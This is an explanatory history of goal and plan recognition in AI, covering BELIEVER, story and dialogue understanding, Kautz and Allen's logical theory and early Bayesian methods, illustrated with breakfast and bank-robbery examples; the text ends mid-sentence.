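# Goal and plan recognition in AI: its history since the 1970s and why end-to-end deep learning was slow to master it

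## What it means to recognise a goal or a plan

Goal and plan recognition is the branch of artificial intelligence that tries to infer an agent's goal, and its plan for reaching that goal, from its actions. The agent may be a cook, a driver, a video game player or a hacker in a network. Researchers have wanted such systems for smart homes, tutoring software, story understanding and robots that work beside people. *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, a tutorial at the AAAI conference (Mirsky, Keren and Geib, 2026), starts from a definition that Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson published in 1978. Under that definition, a recogniser takes in a sequence of actions, infers the goal behind them, and organises them into a structure that shows which actions serve which subgoals.

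In the tutorial's running example, Alice wants something to drink and something to eat for breakfast. She can drink either coffee, which requires a mug and ground beans, or juice, which requires a glass and pressed oranges. She can eat either a bagel with cream cheese or cereal with milk.

A goal is a state of affairs that Alice wants to bring about, such as a full mug of coffee on the table. Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning*, define a plan as a sequence of actions that achieves a goal, and an intention as a commitment to carrying out a plan. Alice may know how to make juice, and so have a plan for it, without intending to make any this morning.

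### Three tasks in one kitchen

Researchers have used the name "plan recognition" for at least three problems, which Mirsky and colleagues distinguish by their inputs, their outputs and what makes them hard.

| Task | Input | Output | Central difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity recognition | A stream of noisy sensor readings | A label for each stretch of time | Noise in the readings |
| Goal recognition | An ordered sequence of symbols, such as action names | A goal, perhaps with a probability | Evidence that supports several conflicting goals |
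| Plan recognition | An ordered sequence of symbols, such as action names | A structure of steps and subgoals, done and still to do | Fitting small observations into larger patterns |

In Alice's kitchen, activity recognition turns camera footage into labels such as "opens fridge" and "grinds beans". Her back may hide the grinder, but a camera at a better angle would show what she is doing. Goal recognition starts from these labels. If Alice takes out the milk, even a correct label does not settle whether she wants cereal or white coffee. As well as the goal, plan recognition must find that breakfast has a drink part and a food part, that the beans are ready, and that brewing and pouring are still to come.

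Whether something counts as an action or a goal depends on the level at which one looks. *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, a review, gives the example of going to the bakery, which is an action for somebody who wants bread and a goal for somebody who is looking for the front door key. Researchers have also used the terms loosely. Masters and Vered (2021), in *What's the Context?*, point out that the founding paper "Plan Recognition as Planning" was about recognising goals, and that several later papers declare "plan recognition" and "goal recognition" interchangeable. They would keep the terms separate, because one can tell the goal from a plan but not always the plan from a goal. For example, an observer can be sure that a walker is heading for the station without knowing which streets the walker will take.

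The term "intent recognition" is even more ambiguous. In the tutorial, Geib advises, "Don't use this term. Nothing good comes from it." He says that lay people use "intent" to mean some ineffable quality that sets human action apart from a machine's. Some philosophers mean a commitment to a plan, which is the sense Maynard and colleagues give to "intention". Other philosophers mean a mental state in which an agent believes that certain actions will bring about what it desires, and that it will perform them for that purpose. In the military, the word means what the senior officer wanted to happen. The review adds a sense from language technology, where intent recognition means sorting sentences by what the speaker wants. The tutorial and the workshop series behind it still have "Intent Recognition" in their titles.

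### Whether the agent minds being watched

Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, credits Cohen, Perrault and Allen with introducing the terms "keyhole" and "intended" recognition in 1981. In keyhole recognition, Alice does not know that the robot is watching, or does not care. In intended recognition, she deliberately makes her purpose easy to read, for instance by holding up the mug. In adversarial recognition, which some authors call obstructed or deceptive, she hides her purpose. If the breakfast is a surprise, she might take down a glass and then make coffee.

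Most work assumes the keyhole case, because the recogniser then doesn't have to allow for actions meant to mislead it. Meneguzzi and Pereira (2021) warn in *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* that this assumption has left many leading algorithms vulnerable to deception.

### The formal problem

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) uses the now-standard formulation, which defines a goal recognition problem as a tuple ⟨Ξ, I, 𝒢, O⟩, where Ξ is a domain, I the initial state, 𝒢 a finite set of candidate goals, and O an ordered sequence of observed actions. One candidate is the true goal, and the recogniser does not know which.

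The domain consists of facts that can be true or false and actions that change them. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. "Pour coffee" requires coffee in the pot and an empty mug, and afterwards the mug is full and no longer empty. In symbols, action *a* turns state *s* into (*s* ∪ Add(*a*)) \ Del(*a*). A planner is a program that is given a goal and searches for a chain of such actions leading to it from the initial state. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) describes plan recognition as "like planning in reverse", because a recogniser is given part of the plan and searches for the goal and the rest of the plan.

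A list of candidate goals, which the 1978 definition does not include, makes recognition much easier because the recogniser only has to choose from the list. But if Alice came into the kitchen to clean the grinder, and that goal is not on the list, the recogniser will choose wrongly.

The answer to the problem is the posterior P(G | O), the probability of each goal given the observations. Bayes' rule supplies it:

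P(G | O) = P(O | G) × P(G) / P(O)

P(G), the prior, is the probability of the goal before the observer has seen any actions. P(O | G), the likelihood, is the probability of the observed actions if G is the goal. P(O) only scales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose Alice wants exactly one of three things, and her habits are invented for this example. She takes out the milk, then a bowl. For simplicity, we assume the two actions are independent given her goal.

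| | White coffee | Cereal | Juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability of taking milk | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Posterior after the milk | 0.517 | 0.466 | 0.017 |
| Probability of taking a bowl | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Posterior after the bowl | 0.065 | 0.933 | 0.002 |

For coffee, the product is 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30. The corresponding products are 0.27 for cereal and 0.01 for juice, and dividing each by their sum, 0.58, gives the third row. The milk makes juice very unlikely but leaves coffee and cereal almost equally likely, and the bowl then distinguishes between those two.

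The priors affect which goal leads. If the three goals had been equally likely at the start, cereal would have led after the milk alone, by 0.58 to 0.39. Masters and Vered report that papers often assume equal priors "without loss of generality" and leave it unclear whether their methods can handle unequal ones. They also list a single, unchanging goal among the default assumptions. But Alice may well want both coffee and cereal, and Mirsky and colleagues still list agents with several goals as an open challenge.

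### Libraries, models and gaps in the evidence

Applying Bayes' rule is easier than obtaining the likelihoods, which requires a model of how people go about achieving each goal.

A plan library is a hand-written collection of the known ways to achieve each goal. Its recipe for coffee might be to grind beans, brew, fetch a mug and pour. Kautz acknowledges that the method suits domains where the designer can list every way of achieving a goal in advance, and that it recognises only stereotyped behaviour. If the mugs are all dirty and Alice drinks her coffee from a jam jar, the library has no entry for it. A domain model lists actions with their preconditions and effects instead of recipes, and a planner computes plans from it on demand. The planner can find a plan that uses the jam jar, provided that the model lists the jar as something that holds liquid. Ramírez and Geffner note that one can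 translate a library into a domain model, as long as no recipe contains itself, but not the other way round.

This generality has a drawback, which *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues, 2023) illustrates with an invented example. A woman drinks two beers in front of the television and then gets up to go to the toilet. Two planning-based recognisers had four candidate goals: preparing a meal, watching television, showering and using the toilet. After 28 observed actions, including drinking the beers, they gave each goal a probability of 0.25. Showering and using the toilet remained equally likely until the fifth step of her walk, when she reached the toilet and the probability of using it rose to 0.73. Most people would have guessed sooner because of the beer, but the recognisers could not use that connection,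 since drinking beer is not a precondition of using a toilet.

Those recognisers received the actions one by one from the beginning, which researchers call online recognition. Many benchmarks instead provide an ordered sample of the plan's actions, with gaps anywhere. Gusmão and colleagues use this definition, in which the observation percentage is the share of the plan's actions in the sample. A sample of half the actions in an eight-step plan for making cereal may therefore include the last step, pouring milk over the flakes, which reveals the goal. The first half of the plan cannot include that step, and may be mostly walking and opening cupboards. A robot that is supposed to help with breakfast has only the opening actions to go on, so a good score at "50 per cent observed" is much less relevant to it if the sampled actions were scattered through the plan.

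A record of actions can contain errors as well as gaps. Masters and Vered use "noise" only for recorded actions that never happened, such as when the camera logs Alice taking a glass but she took a mug. If she opens the wrong cupboard first and the camera logs it, the record is accurate but her behaviour is suboptimal. A method that can handle such detours may still fail when the camera records the wrong action.

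### Measuring a recogniser

A recogniser usually returns the goal with the highest probability, or several goals if they tie. Gusmão and colleagues define three measures for such answers:

- Accuracy is the percentage of problems in which the true goal is among the goals returned.
- Spread is the average number of goals returned.
- Precision is an average over problems, where a problem scores one divided by the number of goals returned if the true goal is among them, and zero if it is not.

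Ramírez and Geffner already counted a recogniser's answer as correct in 2010 if the true goal tied for first place, and they also reported how many goals were tied. This convention is defensible, since "coffee or cereal" may be the best answer when the recogniser has only seen someone get the milk. But it also lets a recogniser score 100% by returning the whole list of possible goals every time.

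Gusmão and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on Campus, a benchmark with short plans and two candidate goals per problem. Given a tenth of each plan, the model reached 100% accuracy and a conventional algorithm reached 87%. But the model's spread, the average number of goals it returned, was 1.9, against 1.1 for the algorithm. Its precision was 53%, against 80% for the algorithm and an expected 50% for picking one goal at random. With 15 problems, these figures imply that GPT-4o returned both candidates 14 times and a single candidate once.

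Other papers guard against this differently. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) uses an agreement ratio, which divides the number of goals that appear in both the answer and a reference set by the number that appear in either. Wilken and colleagues do not count a tied goal as correct. *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) reports the share of correct goals among all the goals predicted. Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers treat ties the same way.

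A recogniser can reason correctly and still name the wrong goal because, as Ramírez and Geffner observe, the evidence sometimes favours a goal other than the true one. Suppose Alice takes out milk and a bowl for the cat and then makes coffee. An observer who saw the milk and bowl and guessed that she was making cereal still made the best guess from that evidence.

### Neural networks and the puzzle

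One can also try to learn the link between actions and goals from examples instead of writing a library or a model. *A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition* (Amado, Shainkopf and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "model-free" for recognition without a predefined model. The tool is often a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Each layer multiplies its input by a grid of weights, adds another set of numbers, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. A deep network stacks several such layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. Training requires sequences of observations paired with their true goals. A loss function measures how wrong the network's predictions are, and gradient descent repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image and suit pictures.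 Recurrent networks, including the long short-term memory (LSTM) type, carry an internal state from one step to the next and suit sequences.

"End-to-end" means that a single network infers the goal from raw observations. Maynard and colleagues contrast this with hybrids, such as a 2017 system in which a network labelled a cook's individual actions and a symbolic algorithm then inferred the goal from a hand-written plan library. The library could not adapt to the network's labelling mistakes. An end-to-end network is not divided in this way and needs no plan library written by hand.

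In 2019, Maynard and colleagues noted that networks could recognise drumming or skydiving in a short video, but that end-to-end learning had made little progress on longer sequences of actions in pursuit of a goal. The two tasks look similar, since both turn a sequence into a label, so why did networks that could label short clips not soon learn to infer goals?

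## From psychology and dialogue to a logical theory, 1975 to 1991

The earliest plan recognisers took as input a description in words of what somebody did, rather than raw data. Their designers wanted to explain how a reader infers the person's purpose from such a description. Charles Schmidt, a psychologist at Rutgers University, began this work in the early 1970s. His group wrote a program called BELIEVER as a theory of how people understand each other's actions.

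### BELIEVER

Schmidt's *Understanding Human Action* (1975) based its account of plans on the distinction between enabling a later action and acting in order to enable it. Suppose Alice walks to the bakery, sees a wallet on the floor and keeps it. The walk enabled her to take the wallet, but it does not follow that she went there to take it.

Schmidt treated a plan as a set of beliefs about how to reach a goal, which an observer attributes to the actor to explain the actor's actions. The observer cannot see these beliefs, and Schmidt knew of no evidence for a reliable rule for inferring them. He proposed that observers weigh reasons. If one action made a later one possible, that is a reason to think the actor planned it that way. The observer's other knowledge may count for or against this conclusion, and the observer has understood the action once the reasons form a consistent set.

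One movement can therefore count as several different acts. Handing somebody a quarter may be buying, repaying or helping, depending on which beliefs and motives the observer has reason to attribute to the giver. Schmidt worked out the beliefs behind a request. The speaker must believe, among other things, that the hearer can do what she asks and was not going to do it anyway. A program that includes these conditions can connect a request with what came before it. If a colleague asks whether you drove to work today and then asks for a lift home, the first question was meant to check whether you could give one. Schmidt also listed social rules, such as the rule that a person who turns down a request owes an explanation. He admitted that the procedures for finding an actor's plan still needed much work.

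Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson (1978), in *The plan recognition problem*, limited the theory to sequences of actions by a single actor. Blaylock (2001), in *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue*, describes the experiments behind the program. The experimenters gave subjects a description of a sequence of actions and stopped at certain points to ask what the actor was trying to do. In other experiments, they asked subjects to recall the events or predict the next action.

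In their summaries, the subjects attributed beliefs and intentions to the actor. They gave one hypothesis at a time, even when the actions were very ambiguous. If they lacked details, they kept the hypothesis vague, as in "John is getting something to eat", and if a later action ruled it out, they proposed another that fitted. This is decent evidence of how people report their thinking, but asking for a summary encourages a single answer, so they may have had alternatives in mind that they didn't mention. And because the subjects worked from descriptions, the summaries are not evidence of how people recognize actions they see.

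The group modelled the program on this behaviour. Schmidt and Sridharan (1977), in *Plan Recognition Using a Hypothesize and Revise Paradigm*, gave the method its name. In Blaylock's account it works as follows:

1. The program starts with general knowledge of the world and of particular plans. From an observation, it forms one hypothesis about the actor's plan.
2. It lays out the hypothesis as an "expected plan structure", a graph of actions in which links show that the result of one action supplies a precondition of another.
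3. It compares each new observation with the graph. An action that matches moves into a "grounded plan structure", and the plan is fully grounded when the program has observed every action in it.
4. A set of propositions describes how the actions must relate to each other. If an observation violates one of them, the program drops the hypothesis.
5. The way in which the hypothesis failed determines which revision rules apply. These rules generate a set of possible revisions, which the program should check before selecting one.

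Suppose the program reads that Alice took out the milk and then a bowl. It might guess that she is making cereal and predict that she will get the flakes next. If she instead puts the bowl on the floor, the guess fails, because she would need the bowl within reach of her spoon to eat the cereal. A good revision would keep both earlier actions in the plan but change the goal to feeding the cat.

But Alice could also be clearing the table, or she might have dropped a spoon and need both hands to look for it. The program needed a way to choose among such revisions, but the group neither defined nor implemented one. This was a large gap because the method kept only one hypothesis, and everything afterwards depended on replacing it well. BELIEVER also could not represent a plan whose steps are themselves plans, or an actor who switches back and forth between two plans.

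Most later systems did the opposite of the subjects, starting with many possible plans and discarding those that no longer fit. Blaylock credits Neal Lesh, who built a recogniser for computer users' goals, with pointing out this irony. Keeping many hypotheses takes memory and time, but a recogniser that has kept the right one does not have to generate it again.

### Stories

Understanding a story requires the same kind of inference, because writers leave out most of their characters' reasons for acting. In the 1970s Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed that readers fill the gaps with scripts, which list the usual events of a stock situation such as a meal in a restaurant. The program SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) used scripts to summarise and paraphrase stories, including newspaper articles, and to answer questions about them.

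Scripts only help with situations that have a usual course. A story might begin, "The coffee tin was empty. Alice picked up her car keys." Few people have a script in which an empty tin leads to car keys, but readers see the connection. Robert Wilensky's program PAM (Plan Applier Mechanism) used knowledge of plans as well as scripts to understand such stories. A reader can work backwards from the keys: Alice needs them to drive, she can drive to a shop, and the shop sells coffee, which she would want if the tin is empty. Each link is a guess, since people also pick up their keys to go to work.

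Wilensky later worked at Berkeley on the UNIX Consultant, a program that answered beginners' questions in English about using the UNIX operating system. It had to infer the purpose of the person talking to it.

### What a speaker wants

The same question can call for different answers, so a robot needs to know the plan behind it. Blaylock gives the example of a person who asks a robot, "Do you have a watch?" If the person has just glanced at his bare wrist, the robot should tell him the time. If he is arguing with a friend about which watches robots wear, it should name the make. If he is trapped in a burning room and collecting parts for an escape device, "yes" is enough.

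The philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle had described utterances such as requests, assertions and warnings as actions, which they called speech acts. In *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, Cohen and Perrault (1979) defined requesting and informing with preconditions and effects, like physical actions, so that a planning program could use them. The main effect of a request is that the hearer believes the speaker wants something done. A program can then include both walking to a counter and asking a question in the same plan.

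An agent who plans such acts needs a model of what other people believe, including what they believe about her. Two people who disagree need two levels of belief, since each must represent her own belief and what she thinks the other believes. A successful liar needs three, because she must believe that her victim believes that she believes what she said. Someone who suspects the lie needs four, and Cohen and Perrault saw no upper limit.

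Cohen and Perrault's initial definitions of requesting and informing did not combine properly to form a question, which is a request to inform. A passenger who asks for a train's gate does not know the answer, so she cannot plan for the clerk to tell her, say, "gate 8". She must be able to believe that the clerk knows the gate without knowing it herself. Cohen and Perrault revised the definitions to allow this, and then again so that a speaker could plan to request a request, as in "Ask Tom to open the door".

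A program by Cohen could construct most of the plans in the paper. It handled requests, statements and questions in conversations with a practical task and a fixed topic, and left out the obligations and feelings that Schmidt had wanted to include. Cohen and Perrault also separated the set of plans that could lie behind an utterance from the process a hearer uses to pick one. James Allen worked on that process.

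One example from this line of work is a driver who asks a stranger, "Where's the nearest service station?" In Allen's approach, the stranger can reason from the utterance to an action and then to a goal:

1. The words are a question, and a question is a request to inform. The driver wants the stranger to tell her where the station is.
2. The effect of telling her is that she knows where it is, so she probably wants to know.
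3. Knowing where a place is is a precondition of going there, so she probably wants to go there.
4. Being at a service station is a precondition of buying petrol there, so she probably wants to buy petrol.
5. The effect of buying petrol is a full tank, which is a plausible goal.

The stranger can now check whether the plan will work. The driver can buy petrol only if the station is open, and she may not know that it is shut. So the stranger replies, "It's closed," even though the driver did not ask about opening hours. A program that only answered her question would have sent her to a closed station. Knowing the whole plan, a helpful stranger might also mention the next station along the road.

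A helper can go further and adopt the goal. When a customer asks a shop clerk where the steaks are, the clerk may reply, "How many do you want?" The clerk has inferred that the customer wants steaks and has decided to get them. The same reasoning applies to indirect requests. "Do you know when the train leaves?" is usually a request for the departure time, but a parent dropping off a child at the station may ask it wanting only a yes or a no.

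These inferences reverse the rules that support them. Buying petrol at a station requires being there, but somebody who goes to a service station may want a sandwich, a toilet or a job. Under Allen's rules, therefore, an action only "may" be part of a plan. Kautz objects that such rules generate "staggering numbers of possible plans", and that the formal theory doesn't determine which rules to apply or when to stop. A real recogniser needs heuristics for that, and its answers depend on them as much as on the rules.

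### Longer conversations and mistaken plans

One question often reveals little about a speaker's plan, but several questions in a row may belong to the same plan. Sandra Carberry built a system that advised college students about courses and degrees. Her contribution was to keep the inferred plan from one utterance to the next and fit each new question into it, close to the part under discussion. For example, a student might ask what she has to take before a statistics course and then ask, "Who is teaching it?" The second question on its own could serve many purposes, but after the first, it most likely belongs to a plan to take the course.

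Litman (1985), in *Plan Recognition and Discourse Analysis*, found that models of speakers' goals had difficulty with interruptions such as clarifications and corrections. A passenger who learns that her train leaves from gate 7 might ask where gate 7 is, but this question is not a step in the usual plan for taking a train. Litman added "meta-plans", which are plans about other plans, such as a plan to clarify another plan or correct one that has gone wrong. Her recogniser put a clarification on top of a stack and returned to the plan underneath when the clarification ended. It also used linguistic clues to the structure of a dialogue, which earlier plan-based models had mostly ignored.

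A harder problem arises when the speaker's plan cannot work. Suppose a passenger asks a clerk which platform the airport train leaves from, but only buses go to the airport. A recogniser limited to correct plans will find none that involves a train to the airport. Pollack (1986), in *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers*, traced such failures to the assumption, made in all existing models of conversation, that the actor and the observer have the same beliefs about the actions in question. Her model drops this assumption and treats plans as mental phenomena. The clerk can then infer that the passenger believes a train goes to the airport, and answer, "There isn't one, but the bus leaves from outside."

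This was close to Schmidt's view of a plan as a set of attributed beliefs. Most recognisers, however, used plan libraries that left no room for differing beliefs. *Plan Recognition For Intelligent Interfaces* (1988), from Bell Labs, explains why such libraries were attractive. If every agent's knowledge of plans is valid and complete, one library will do for everybody, and recognition becomes searching or parsing. The paper set out to relax that assumption. Henry Kautz and Allen, at the University of Rochester, made a similar assumption explicit and asked what followed from it.

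### Kautz and Allen's theory

Kautz and Allen published the theory in 1986, and Kautz gave a long account of it in 1991. He wanted a recogniser's conclusions to follow by ordinary deduction from the observations, its knowledge of plans, and a short list of stated assumptions. If several plans could explain the observations, the recogniser should conclude whatever the simplest of them have in common.

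The main alternative was abduction, in which the recogniser looks for a plan that implies the observations. Kautz thought this requirement was too strong. Suppose the recogniser has a plan for getting food by going to a supermarket, and it observes that someone has walked to the A&P on Franklin Street. The plan implies a trip to some supermarket, but not that the person would choose that one or walk there. The recogniser could add the missing details as assumptions, but it would then need a principled way to decide which assumptions to allow, since assuming the observation itself would explain it trivially.

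In Kautz's theory, the plan library is an event hierarchy, in which "event" covers both actions and plans. Abstraction links connect a type of event to a more general type; for example, making spaghetti is a kind of making noodles. Decomposition links connect an event to its steps, such as making a pasta dish to making noodles. Steps can have conditions, for instance that the cook boils the same noodles she made, and does so after making them. The "End" events at the top of the hierarchy are those that people do for their own sake, not as steps in anything else.

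The hierarchy alone does not justify any conclusions about purposes. In the hierarchy, every pasta dish involves making noodles, but it does not follow that everyone who makes noodles is making a pasta dish. Kautz therefore adds four kinds of assumptions.

- Exhaustiveness: the listed kinds of an event are the only kinds. If the possible sauces are marinara, Alfredo and pesto, and the cook is making neither of the last two, she is making marinara.
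- Disjointness: two types of events do not overlap unless the hierarchy says so. A pasta dish is not a meat dish, at least until somebody adds meat ravioli to the library.
- Component/use: every event that is not an End event is a step in some larger event, and the hierarchy lists every event it could be a step in. If boiling occurs only in pasta dishes, a cook who is boiling something is making a pasta dish.
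- Minimum cardinality: the observations belong to as few End events as possible.

Together, the first three assumptions mean that the library is complete. They depend only on the hierarchy, so a program can work them out before it receives any observations. The minimum cardinality assumption also depends on the observations. The recogniser first assumes that there are no End events, then at most one, then at most two, and so on, stopping at the smallest number consistent with its information.

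Suppose the recogniser is told that the cook has no cream, and so cannot make Alfredo sauce, and it observes her making noodles. Only pasta dishes include that step, so the recogniser can infer that she is making one and predict that she will boil the noodles later. Without Alfredo sauce, the remaining pasta dishes are spaghetti marinara and spaghetti pesto. Both need spaghetti, so the recogniser can infer that the noodles are spaghetti before it can tell which sauce she will make. If it then observes her making marinara sauce, that step could be part of spaghetti marinara or chicken marinara. Assuming she is preparing a single dish, only spaghetti marinara fits both observations.

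### The gun and the bank

Kautz's best-known example has four End events: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. Hiking involves going to the woods. Hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods. Robbing a bank involves getting a gun and going to a bank, and cashing a cheque involves going to a bank.

Suppose the recogniser's only observation is that somebody has got a gun. It cannot infer from the hierarchy alone that the person is hunting or robbing a bank, or even that there is any End event, because the rules only allow inference from plans to steps. A reversed rule, that anyone who gets a gun and goes to a bank is robbing it, would misclassify a hunter who cashes a cheque on the way to the woods. The recogniser would also have to observe both steps before it could infer anything, which defeats the purpose of predicting what the person will do next.

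The component/use assumption supplies what is missing. Let G(*e*) mean that event *e* is an act of getting a gun, H(*p*) that *p* is a hunt, and R(*p*) that *p* is a bank robbery, and let step(*p*) be the gun-getting step of *p*. The assumption is then:

∀e. G(e) → ∃p. [H(p) ∨ R(p)] ∧ e = step(p)

In words, whenever somebody gets a gun, getting it is a step in either a hunt or a bank robbery. So the person is hunting or robbing a bank, and will go to the woods or to a bank.

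Next, the recogniser learns that the person went to a bank. By the same kind of assumption, going to a bank is part of cashing a cheque or of a robbery. It is tempting to conclude that the person is robbing the bank, since a robbery is on both lists. But the gun could still be for a hunt and the trip to the bank for a cheque. To rule that out, the recogniser has to assume that there is at most one End event:

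∀x,y. End(x) ∧ End(y) → x = y

One event now has to account for both the gun and the bank. A hunt cannot also be a bank robbery, because the two event types are disjoint, and only a robbery has both steps.

| What the recogniser knows | What it assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Someone got a gun | Nothing beyond the hierarchy | Nothing about the purpose |
| Someone got a gun | The hierarchy is complete | Hunting or robbing a bank |
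| The person also went to a bank | The hierarchy is complete | Hunting or robbing a bank, and cashing a cheque or robbing a bank |
| The person also went to a bank | The hierarchy is complete, and there is at most one End event | Robbing a bank |
| The same, and the person is not robbing a bank | The hierarchy is complete, and there are at most two End events | Hunting and cashing a cheque |

In the last row, no single End event can explain the observations, so the recogniser allows two. It drops the conclusion that the person was robbing the bank when new information contradicts it, which ordinary deduction from fixed premises does not allow. Kautz makes this possible by letting the observations determine which simplicity assumption applies.

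The method can also separate simultaneous tasks. In another of Kautz's examples, a computer user copies the file "foo" to "bar", copies "jack" to "sprat", and then deletes "foo". The plan library contains two plans that involve copying: renaming a file (copy it, then delete the original) and modifying a file (copy it as a backup, edit the original, then delete the backup). Each plan contains only one copy, so the two copies must belong to separate plans. Deleting "foo" fits a plan to rename "foo" as "bar", but not a plan for "jack", where "foo" is neither the original nor the backup. The recogniser can therefore conclude that the user has renamed "foo" and is either renaming or modifying "jack". An operating system might then mention that a single "move" command would have done the renaming.

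Kautz connected the assumptions with circumscription, John McCarthy's method for formalising the idea that nothing happens except what one has reason to believe happens. Exhaustiveness, disjointness and component/use each correspond to a particular circumscription of the hierarchy. The preference for the fewest End events does not, because circumscription removes events from an explanation only when the remaining events still explain the observations. It would not prefer robbing a bank to the pair of hunting and cashing a cheque, since the robbery is not part of that pair.

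The full theory was impractical to compute. Checking whether a set of assumptions is consistent is undecidable in general, so no program can do it correctly in every case. Kautz wrote faster algorithms that draw only some of the conclusions. For each observation, they build a graph of the End events that could explain it, then try to merge the graphs. In the worst case, there are on the order of 2ⁿ consistent ways to group *n* observations into plans, so twenty observations could have about a million groupings. Kautz suggested assuming that each new action continues the plan the agent worked on most recently, if it can. According to Kautz, all earlier systems had some version of this rule. It reduces the number of groupings to the order of *n*, but risks errors when people switch tasks.

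Marc Vilain found a way to speed up part of the problem by treating recognition as parsing, for which efficient algorithms already existed. A plan library divides a pasta dish into noodles, sauce and boiling, much as a grammar divides a sentence into a noun phrase and a verb phrase. A parser can therefore treat observed actions as words and look for the plan as it would look for the structure of a sentence. Parsing is fast partly because words come in a fixed order and belong to one sentence at a time. A cook can make the sauce before the noodles and start a second dish while the water heats, so these restrictions rule out much of what made Kautz's theory general.

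### What the theory could not do

Kautz acknowledged the theory's limits. It has no explicit representation of goals or beliefs, so it cannot describe Pollack's mistaken passenger. It also assumes that every act has a purpose, but people make mistakes and change their minds halfway. For simple cases, Kautz suggested adding an End event called "Error", with any single action as its only step. He also doubted that one could always say what the End events are, since "stay alive" might be the only one.

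Another problem was that the recogniser took statements such as "the cook is making noodles" as its input. This is reasonable for a written story or typed commands, but a person in a kitchen sees hands moving and somehow recognises that John is rolling out dough. Kautz wrote that the gap between low-level perception and high-level inference remained wide and that few had tried to bridge it.

Assuming that the library is complete can make the recogniser mistake an unfamiliar plan for a familiar one, which is worse than failing to recognise it. Suppose somebody gets a gun in order to hand it in to the police. The example library has no such plan, so the recogniser validly deduces the false conclusion that the person is hunting or robbing a bank. Allen's chaining could in principle have built the missing plan from the preconditions and effects of actions. Kautz chose to give up this ability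 because chaining can construct infinitely many plans and he had no way to control the search. He added that one might instead treat understanding new plans as an advanced kind of learning.

The theory also could not rank the explanations it left open. If somebody goes to a bank and the recogniser knows nothing else, it concludes that the person is cashing a cheque or robbing the bank, and it treats the two alike. When the gun is added, the preference for fewer plans selects the robbery, even in a town where many hunters stop at the bank on Saturdays, because it ignores how common each plan is. Kautz acknowledged that a probabilistic approach could use such knowledge and that nothing in his theory ruled it out. But he saw a difficulty in that his logical language could describe infinitely many plans, so one could not simply list them all and give each a probability. Eugene Charniak and Robert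 Goldman were already working on a Bayesian alternative.

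## Probabilities over plan libraries, 1991 to 2009

Kautz's recogniser prefers the explanation with the fewest plans, regardless of how common each plan is, so it can choose a far less likely explanation. Suppose, using invented figures for his gun and bank example, that on a given Saturday one resident in fifty goes hunting, one in ten cashes a cheque, and one in a hundred thousand robs a bank. If hunting and cashing a cheque are independent, one resident in five hundred does both. Kautz's recogniser would infer that someone who has got a gun and gone to a bank is robbing it, but that person is about 200 times as likely to be going hunting and cashing a cheque.

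Probabilistic methods keep the sensible part of his rule. Each extra plan multiplies an explanation's probability by another fraction, so when plans are about equally common, the explanation with fewer plans is more probable. Goldman, Geib and Miller make this point in favour of Bayesian methods in *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (1999). They credit Eugene Charniak as the first to argue that plan recognition is a kind of abduction.

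### A network for each story

Charniak and Robert Goldman worked at Brown University on Wimp3, a program that read very short stories in English. It used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain statements joined by arrows. An arrow from "flu" to "fever" means that flu affects the chance of a fever, and a table attached to "fever" gives its probability with and without flu. If a fever is observed, an algorithm can calculate the probability of flu.

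A designer can draw a medical network in advance, but a story may mention almost anything. Charniak and Goldman (1991), in *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, therefore gave the program a store of general facts and a set of rules for building a network from them. Wimp3 added to the network as it read, then looked for the most probable plans. Carroll and Charniak (1991), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of Marker-Passing Techniques for Plan-Recognition*, describe how it found plans worth adding. Take the sentence "Jack went to the supermarket":

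1. The words give the program two things to explain, an act of going and a supermarket.
2. From each of these concepts, the program spreads marks to neighbouring concepts in its store of facts. A supermarket is a kind of shop, and it is where supermarket shopping happens. Going somewhere is a step in shopping.
3. The two trails of marks meet at "supermarket shopping". The path between them amounts to a hypothesis that Jack went there to shop.
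4. The program adds this hypothesis to the network, with separate nodes for the claims that this supermarket is the shop in the plan and that this trip is the trip in the plan.
5. It evaluates the network to see how probable the plan has become.

Most paths of this kind are useless, and in earlier programs the bad paths far outnumbered the good ones. Wimp3 avoided many bad paths by calculating an upper limit on a path's probability as the marks spread, and stopping when the limit fell too low. On 25 test stories, the search still returned 747 paths. Quick filters reduced these to 109, and 68 of those had enough supporting evidence to be worth evaluating. Carroll and Charniak judged 64 of the 68 to be good, because the evidence made the suggested plans at least 1,000 times as probable as before.

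That is a good result for the search, but it relies on the network's own evaluation of the plans, so the figures do not measure how often a human reader would have chosen the same plan. Speed was also a problem. Evaluating networks took about 90% of the running time even after all this filtering, and that time generally grows exponentially with the size of the network.

The right probabilities also depend on whether the input is a story. *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life* (Charniak and Goldman, 1989) illustrates this with a suicide and a rope in a closet, but the same point can be made with a frying pan. If a story begins, "There was a frying pan in the cupboard. Alice made breakfast," readers expect her to fry something. In real life, most kitchens contain a frying pan, so finding one in Alice's is hardly evidence about her breakfast.

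Charniak and Goldman traced the difference to one number, *E*, the prior probability that two arbitrary things are the same thing. Here the two things are the pan that a fried breakfast would require and the pan in the cupboard. If fried breakfasts and pans are both rare among the possibilities, their assumptions imply roughly that

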